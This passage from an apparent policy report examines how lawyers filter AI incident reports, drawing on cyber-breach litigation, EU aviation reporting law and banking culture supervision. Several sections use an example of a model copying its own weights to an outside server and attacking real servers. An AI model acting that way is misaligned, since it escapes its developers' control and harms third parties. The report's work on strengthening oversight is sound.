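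The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, counted a dozen such disputes since 2015. Courts ordered disclosure in nine and upheld the claim to confidentiality in three. In 2021, a court ordered the convenience store chain Rutter's to produce a report that its outside lawyers had commissioned (Jajko, 2021). The law firm Clark Hill lost its claims to both work-product protection and attorney-client privilege that year, because the court found that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice (Alston & Bird, 2021).

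In 2015, the retailer Target succeeded in protecting confidentiality by running two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for the business. This approach gives engineers a full report while the lawyers get a confidential one. None of the lawyers interviewed ran two investigations mainly to protect confidentiality, because they considered a second investigation too expensive and unnecessary.

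The advice has not changed much since. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) tells companies to leave repairs out of the lawyers' investigation, and warns that sending a report to technical teams tends to weaken its protection. That is sensible legal advice, but the people who run a vulnerable server most need to read about it.

### Lawsuits matter more than notification duties

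The interviews suggest that lawyers avoided reports mainly because of private lawsuits. The duty to notify people of a data breach seems to have mattered less, although it might be expected to encourage companies to filter warnings if the AI Act's reporting duty does. When lawyers explained why they avoided reports, they usually mentioned what claimants could do with them. Their practice also changed after a ruling about evidence in a lawsuit, which did not change the notification duties. The lawyers were describing their own habits from memory, but the timing of the change is hard to explain except by concern about lawsuits.

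US state notification laws require companies to disclose only limited information, so a company can notify its customers without explaining how its security failed. But notification makes the breach public, which can indirectly lead to filtering. Stark, a commentator on data breach litigation, writes that class action lawyers typically start pursuing a company within 24 hours of a cyberattack becoming public. A confidential report to the AI Office should not have this effect unless someone leaks it.

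Outside scrutiny sometimes led to more documentation. Some lawyers would request a final report for a heavily regulated client, to show the regulator that the client had responded properly. Payment card companies require a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and report the findings to the card companies. This requirement is contractual, but it shows that a company can produce a proper report even when it expects lawsuits.

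Still, regulators contribute to the problem. Lawyers feared that sharing information could trigger an investigation, and one law firm answered regulators' questions only orally. One regulator asked for reports "half-heartedly" because usually nobody had written one. An insurance regulator was much more successful because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. The AI Office can threaten fines and restrictions on a model, so it is in a better position than the first regulator, provided it is willing to use those powers.

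The two causes are hard to separate completely. One lawyer requested a full report only if the hackers had stolen no personal information whose theft the company would have to disclose. Such a theft makes both notification and lawsuits more likely, so this habit does not show which one worried the lawyer. Still, lawsuits seem to be the main cause. California's suit against OpenAI may therefore make AI companies' lawyers more cautious than the duty to report to the AI Office does.

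### In-house lawyers and the AI Office

Companies are less able to withhold their lawyers' messages from the Commission under EU law. In 2003, Commission officials investigating possible anti-competitive practices copied two emails between a managing director in the Akzo Nobel group and the company's in-house competition lawyer. The company argued unsuccessfully that the emails were privileged.

In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that privilege in these investigations applies only if the communication is connected to the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent, which rules out an employee. The Court reasoned that in-house lawyers depend on their employer economically and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, even if they belong to a bar association and must follow its ethical rules.

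It is not settled whether this rule applies to requests from the AI Office. The Court limited its statement of the rule to competition law. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) interprets the judgment as covering EU investigations and proceedings generally, whereas vLex's *No Privilege to be an In-House Lawyer in the European Union* refers more cautiously to "certain investigations" by EU bodies. A provider could argue that the rule does not apply because the AI Act is a different law with different powers.

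The broader interpretation is more convincing because the AI Office is part of the Commission, and an in-house lawyer at an AI company depends on the employer as much as one at a chemicals company does. If a court agreed, the AI Office could demand both the engineer's message about the copied weights and the email in which an in-house lawyer proposed "an unexpected file transfer". It could then compare the two versions to detect filtering.

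A company could avoid this by using outside lawyers, as US companies do after a breach. Even then, legal privilege would cover only communications connected to the company's rights of defence, and forwarding the engineer's message to a law firm would not turn the original into legal advice. Avoiding written records would be more effective, because a telephone call leaves no document for the AI Office to obtain under *Akzo Nobel*.

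### Why US courts still matter

The same internal messages at a US laboratory could reach both regulators in Brussels and a court in California. The AI Office must keep an incident report confidential, but a claimant can ask the company for its copy. US courts also disagree on whether a company that gives a privileged document to a regulator can still withhold it from private claimants. A cautious lawyer may therefore want to give the AI Office as little in writing as possible.

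The root cause analysis that the Code requires after a serious incident would probably have little legal protection from disclosure. The company has to write it whether or not anyone sues, so the analysis would be unlikely to pass the test that Capital One failed. The company's lawyers cannot properly advise it to skip the analysis, the way they could after many data breaches. They can still advise it to write one with very little detail, or to conclude that the event was not a serious incident.

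### In defence of the lawyers

Early theories about an incident are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive learned that hackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later showed that the breach had started earlier. If someone had put the first theory in a report, a claimant could have quoted it for years.

Investigators can also overstate problems, sometimes because they want to sell further services. One preliminary report accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which server logs alone cannot establish. It is reasonable to ask for evidence of such a claim. The risk of error is a good reason to correct a report and record why it was changed, but it does not justify leaving the company without a report.

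Woods and colleagues point out that lawyers also advise on notification requirements and help manage the project and the company's reputation. This can be very useful to a small company with no plan for a cyberattack. Lawyers who work with the same investigators on many breaches may also save time, though some investigators complained that routing questions through lawyers caused delays in which evidence could disappear.

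The best argument for privilege is that people speak more frankly when a claimant cannot read what they said. One lawyer noted that companies need candour to improve their security, but that a candid assessment can show claimants how to build their case. This is true, but a confidential discussion helps only the people who take part. If the engineers have to leave the call, the people who can repair the server miss the frank discussion.

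### Protecting the report and disclosing the evidence

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for a company's response to a cyber incident. It would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would cover messages among the company's technical staff. The company could share its findings with regulators and insurers without losing the privilege. An added rule could prevent claimants from using a company's repairs after a breach to argue that its earlier security was inadequate.

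On its own, such a privilege would help careless companies escape responsibility, so the researchers would combine it with compulsory disclosure of evidence. One option is to extend US reporting duties for critical infrastructure to all severe cyber incidents. A more ambitious option is to collect logs and other data automatically through a separate process, so that the company under investigation does not choose what to preserve.

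A similar approach could work for AI. A provider's systems could automatically preserve the logs of every security test, while its engineers discussed the causes of an incident under legal protection. But the EU cannot create a privilege that binds US courts, so a US provider would also need protection under US law. The proposed privilege would also not cover anything written before the incident, including a warning that the company ignored. Claimants would be right to want such a warning, but lawyers worried about liability would especially want to discourage staff from writing one.

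### Which findings apply to AI providers

The incentive to edit reports and limit who reads them should also apply to any AI company that expects a lawsuit in the US. It may even be stronger for a company whose own model broke into a server, because that company has nobody else to blame, while a hacked bank can present itself as the victim of a crime.

The way lawyers took control of breach investigations applies less well to AI companies. Insurers often direct hacked companies to a law firm, which can then choose the outside investigators. An AI company will usually need its own researchers to explain what its model did, and the same people may have to fix it, so lawyers would find it much harder to keep them uninformed. Woods and colleagues also did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who are likely to be the first lawyers to see an engineer's warning. They add that lawyers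 seem less central to incident response outside the US, though their evidence for this is anecdotal.

The findings on security assessments done before a breach are more encouraging. US courts rarely protect these assessments, yet companies carry them out anyway, because most interviewees thought the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments or kept them in draft, but the researchers found little evidence that this seriously harmed prevention. An engineer's warning about a test resembles such an assessment as long as nothing has gone wrong outside the company. Once a model has copied its own weights to an outside server, the warning looks more like the start of a breach investigation, and the company's lawyers will probably treat it as one.

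OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach only partly fits the pattern. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, which most breach lawyers would have advised against. The report leaves out employees' reasoning, which a lawyer who wanted only facts might have welcomed, but engineers often write this way too, so the omission does not show that a lawyer was responsible. The AI Office could ask whether anyone told staff or investigators to leave something out. If *Akzo Nobel* applies, OpenAI would have to hand over any email in which an in-house lawyer gave that instruction, but there may be no such email, because a careful lawyer would have given it by telephone.

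## Aviation and banking: reporting protected by law and culture checked by supervisors

Airlines have at least as much to fear from lawsuits as hacked companies do, yet aviation staff in Denmark alone have filed about 3,700 written reports a year on things that went wrong or nearly did. The law requires them to report and restricts how anyone may use the reports. Banking supervisors have instead tried examining banks' culture themselves.

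### A personal duty to report

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected. This includes near misses, which the Code covers only as background in a report on a serious incident.

The duty to report falls first on individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft designers, mechanics and ground handlers must report certain kinds of events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. If a mechanic finds a cracked part at 9 a.m. on Monday, and she and the airline each take all the time allowed, the authorities will hear of it at 9 a.m. on Sunday.

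Because these deadlines are linked, a company has much less room to argue about when it became "aware" of an incident. The airline's period follows the mechanic's report, so the airline would struggle to claim that the period began only when executives heard about the crack. Under the Code, only the company has to report, so an engineer who keeps quiet does not breach it.

Companies must also run a voluntary reporting system for anything else that staff consider a hazard. An air traffic controller can use it to report that a new procedure confuses people, even if it has not caused an incident yet. The company has to pass on voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk, which leaves it some discretion, but member states can require it to pass on all of them.

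Aviation companies normally do some screening of reports before forwarding them to regulators. In an older British scheme, companies checked whether reports met the regulator's criteria, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. The regulator encouraged companies to tell each person who filed a report whether it had been forwarded. This would be an easy safeguard for an AI company to adopt too, because an engineer who learns that her warning was not forwarded can try another route.

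### Who handles the reports

Each aviation company must appoint one or more people to handle reports independently. These people know who made a report, but other staff may learn this only where absolutely necessary for a safety investigation. The national database contains no names. Small companies can share or outsource this work, so the requirement need not be expensive.

The Regulation requires the people who handle reports to do so with a view to preventing their use for anything other than safety. It does not expressly keep lawyers away from the reports, but rewording one to protect the company in court would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Measure 8.1 of the Code creates an executive role for monitoring risk, but it does not require anyone independent to receive staff reports.

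A less prominent provision comes closest to a rule against legal filtering. Companies and authorities must check the quality of their data, and in particular whether the stored report is consistent with the information they first collected. This is meant to produce reliable statistics. The Code requires no similar check, although at an AI company it would also reveal whether someone had changed "copied part of its own weights" to "an unexpected file transfer".

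The Regulation is also more specific than the Code about what must happen after a report. If a company's analysis reveals a safety risk, the company has 30 days from the original report to send the authority any preliminary results and planned action. The final results should normally follow within three months. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it must ensure the company does more. The company must also regularly tell staff what it has done about reported problems. The Code mentions acting appropriately on internal reports only as an example of a healthy culture.

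### Just culture and its limits

The person who knows most about an incident is often the one who caused it. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet has reason to describe the event vaguely if she expects to lose her job over it. The Code's non-retaliation indicator would not help her much if she admitted the mistake internally, because it covers people who disclose a risk outside the company.

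Aviation's answer is "just culture". Companies do not punish people for actions that are in line with their experience and training, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Article 16 of the Regulation turns this into three protections:

- The employer may not treat staff worse because of what a report contains, whether they wrote it or it mentions them.
- Nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
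- The state does not bring proceedings for an unintentional breach of the law that it learned about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.

The protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Someone who forgot to disconnect a test environment would probably still be protected, but someone who reconnected it to save time, after a colleague had warned that the model was attacking real servers, might not be.

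GAIN Working Group E describes a "substitution test" for less obvious cases. The company asks someone with similar experience whether they would have acted differently, given what people knew at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual serves no useful purpose. At an AI company, another engineer should answer, because a lawyer who already knows how the incident ended may find the mistake much more obvious than it was.

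Immunity can also encourage candour. Alaska Airlines' policy, one of the group's case studies, withdrew protection from employees who left critical information out of their reports. Supervisors could not reject a report without the agreement of the airline's safety division. An AI company could likewise require a second, independent signature before anyone rules that an event is not an incident.

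Staff who think their employer has broken these rules can complain to a body that each member state must designate, and they can inform the Commission. The employer must consult staff representatives before adopting its internal just culture rules, and the designated body may ask to review those rules before they take effect. The Code does not provide for such a body. Signatories write their own policies, and an employee who suffers retaliation must usually go to court, if any law protects her.

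### Limits on how authorities and courts use the reports

Under Article 15, authorities and companies may use reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to attribute blame or liability. The Code has no equivalent rule to prevent the AI Office from using an incident report to justify a fine. The AI Office must keep the report confidential, but that only restricts who sees it.

The same authority therefore wants companies to be frank about their failures and may punish them for those failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that systems aimed at both learning and accountability are rare, because the prospect of fines discourages reporting. It suggests that policymakers may need a separate system for each. The AI Office could accept reports on near misses under aviation-style restrictions while keeping its full powers over serious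 incidents.

A regulator's promise of leniency may not be enough to convince people. New Zealand's aviation authority had decided to act only against recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. GAIN Working Group E reports that the authority did not believe it could fully convince people in aviation until the law changed. The AI Office would face a similar problem if it promised not to punish frank reports but the AI Act still allowed it to.

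Even aviation law leaves companies exposed to lawsuits. A recital of the Regulation states that the ban on legal proceedings does not affect other people's right to bring civil claims, though member states may extend the protection of staff to civil and criminal cases. An airline's lawyers therefore still have a motive to filter reports, but they have much less opportunity, because a named employee has to report within 72 hours to someone who handles reports independently.

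The European Commission's review, five years after the Regulation entered into force, found that companies and authorities had received more reports, and that the reports were more complete and of better quality. It also found difficulties in applying the just culture rules, which suggests that employers and prosecutors do not always respect the immunity written into law.

### What happened in Denmark

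Denmark adopted a similar system well before the EU did. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept controllers from reporting. Parliament unanimously changed the law the next year. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), staff who report within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Staff who fail to report can be fined, and revealing a reporter's identity is also an offence.

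The law also covers events involving two people. If a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller caused, the controller is protected as long as he reports it too. This gives him a good reason to report his mistake before he knows whether anyone else noticed it.

Denmark presented its early results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Its aviation authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control. The table combines the authority's figures with GAIN Working Group E's figures for Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control.

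| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers to Naviair | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year | The new system covered many kinds of events that controllers had not reported before |
| Losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow | 15 in the previous year | 40–50 in the first year | The type of event is the same, but the figures cover only one year on each side |
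| Flight reports, mainly from pilots | Not given | More than 75% higher | The number of reports had fallen sharply after the disclosures of 1997 |

The increase from 15 to 980 is misleading because the 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation. The fairest comparison is with the 40 to 50 such reports in the first year. Reporting of these events roughly tripled, which is still a large improvement.

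The rise in flight reports is harder to interpret because Denmark's paper does not name the year it used for comparison. Part of the increase may have been a recovery. For example, if reports had fallen from 100 in 1996 to 50 in 1998, a 75% increase from that low would bring them to only 88, fewer than before the disclosures.

It is also impossible to tell which part of the reform worked, because the duty to report, confidentiality and immunity all started together. Naviair also briefed its controllers extensively, introduced electronic reporting and set up an investigation department that told staff what became of their reports. The fine for staying silent may have mattered more than the promise of immunity. However, the earlier fall is useful evidence that confidentiality matters, because it followed the disclosures and happened before the other changes.

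More reports do not automatically make flying safer, and the Danish figures don't show how many events went unreported. In one encouraging case, the authority noticed many reports of runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission) and ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for private aviation rise from 23 incursions in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fall to 9 in 2006. A real improvement seems more likely than a drop in pilots' willingness to report, because the authority still received about 3,700 reports in an average year.

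### The banking model behind the Code's risk culture indicators

Much of the Code's language on culture resembles banking guidance from 2014. The Financial Stability Board (2014), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called weak risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis. In a consultation draft the previous year, the Board (2013) set out to explore how supervisors could formally assess culture, particularly at institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system.

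Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the final guidance's four indicators, which correspond closely to parts of the Code.

| Banking indicator | Closest part of the Code | A question the AI Office could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Framework | When did an executive last postpone a launch because of a risk? |
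| Accountability | Mostly Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for what | What happened to the manager who left a warning unanswered? |
| Effective communication and challenge | Clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk | Who objected to the last release, and did the board hear the objection in that person's own words? |
| Incentives | Incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking | Does the head of research lose part of a bonus if a model is late? |

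The banking guidance has no separate headings for the Code's other indicators, which cover staff surveys, internal channels, whistleblower policies and retaliation. As written, the Code is therefore at least as detailed as the guidance about staff who speak up.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) guidance and the Code differ mainly in who uses them. The FSB cannot impose binding rules, so its guidance is soft law like the Code. But it wrote the guidance for supervisors, who can question a bank's board about culture and have legal powers if the answers are unsatisfactory. The Code's indicators are meant for the companies themselves, and no provision commits the AI Office to assessing culture.

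### How supervisors test culture

In 2014, many senior supervisors described risk culture as one of their top priorities, according to Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014), which summarises discussions with supervisors and bank directors. One of them said the approach "looks like supervision did decades ago", because it focused on people instead of models.

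The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, went further than most supervisors by hiring psychologists. Its examiners read documents such as board minutes, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. The minutes may record only that the board "discussed the risk", when an observer saw the chief executive interrupt the only person who objected. If a survey shows that one department rarely raises concerns, interviews can reveal whether it has few problems or whether staff are afraid of their manager.

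These methods have limits because directors tend to behave better when a supervisor is in the room, and staff may give the survey answers they think their employer wants. A bank that knows the questions in advance can also train people to answer them. Observing several meetings and asking about specific past decisions make it harder to give a false impression, but both take a lot of skilled work.

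The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has asked staff at many banks and insurers the same survey questions, so it can compare the results. The AI Office could do something similar, but it supervises few providers of the most advanced models, so comparisons between them would be less reliable. It would learn more by comparing teams within a company, or the same team from one year to the next. It could usefully ask engineers whether the last warning they wrote reached decision-makers with its meaning intact.

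APRA can also make a bank hold more capital if its risk culture is poor. In 2018, an inquiry it had set up found that years of financial success had made Commonwealth Bank complacent about other risks. APRA then raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion, and removed the increase in stages as the bank carried out its repair programme. The AI Office has no comparable tool for a poor risk culture.

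### Whether culture supervision changed conduct

The evidence that this kind of supervision improves conduct is weak. According to Starling (2021), APRA concluded in 2020 that another bank, Westpac, had not made the expected improvements in risk governance after almost two years of remediation. Starling also lists penalties that banks paid that year, including $5.1 billion by Goldman Sachs for deficient risk management and controls, and $920 million by JPMorgan for market manipulation.

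Starling sells technology for managing conduct, so it has an interest in emphasising failures. Penalties also come well after the conduct they punish, and some of the conduct behind these two predated the 2014 guidance. Westpac's slow progress might even count in favour of supervision, since without supervisors nobody outside the bank might have noticed that the repairs were failing.

A fair test would compare similar banks with and without such supervision, but supervisors choose the banks that worry them most, and those banks may have more scandals afterwards even if supervision helps. It is therefore safer to treat supervision as a way to find a bad culture than as a proven way to fix one. For legal filtering, finding the problem would be useful even without fixing it, because a company that filters warnings can otherwise look healthy on nearly every indicator in the Code.

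### Do more internal reports lead to more lawsuits?

A company's lawyers might still worry that every additional report gives claimants more evidence. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether companies with more internal reports face more legal trouble. They analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, which runs the companies' hotlines.

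Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the link for companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their reporting systems, which is a typical difference between companies.

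| Period after the reports | Difference in pending lawsuits | Difference in total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The researchers attribute this to managers learning about problems early enough to solve them. They also found no evidence that active use of internal systems was associated with more reports to regulators. This offers some reassurance to companies that fear a hotline will encourage staff to complain outside the company.

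But the link may have other causes. In the earlier version, companies that used their systems actively were older and more profitable, while those with weaker governance used them less. Good managers could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports achieved nothing. Stubben and Welch accounted for related differences between companies, but it is hard to measure how well a company is run.

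Companies that expect lawsuits might also discourage staff from using a hotline. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see one as "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation". Such a company would have few reports and many lawsuits, but the missing reports would not have caused the lawsuits.

The reports are also quite unlike an engineer's warning about a model. Almost 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. A company can often settle a harassment complaint before it becomes a lawsuit, but it is less clear that the company could settle early after ignoring a warning that its model might break into someone's server.

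The study nevertheless makes it hard to defend the assumption that fewer reports mean less legal risk. It also gives the AI Office a reason not to treat a high number of internal reports as a bad sign, since doing so would give companies an incentive to discourage reporting. However, a count alone does not show whether reports were filtered on their way to executives. Stubben and Welch could not read what staff had written, so they would have counted a report that someone later reworded beyond recognition the same as one that reached executives intact.
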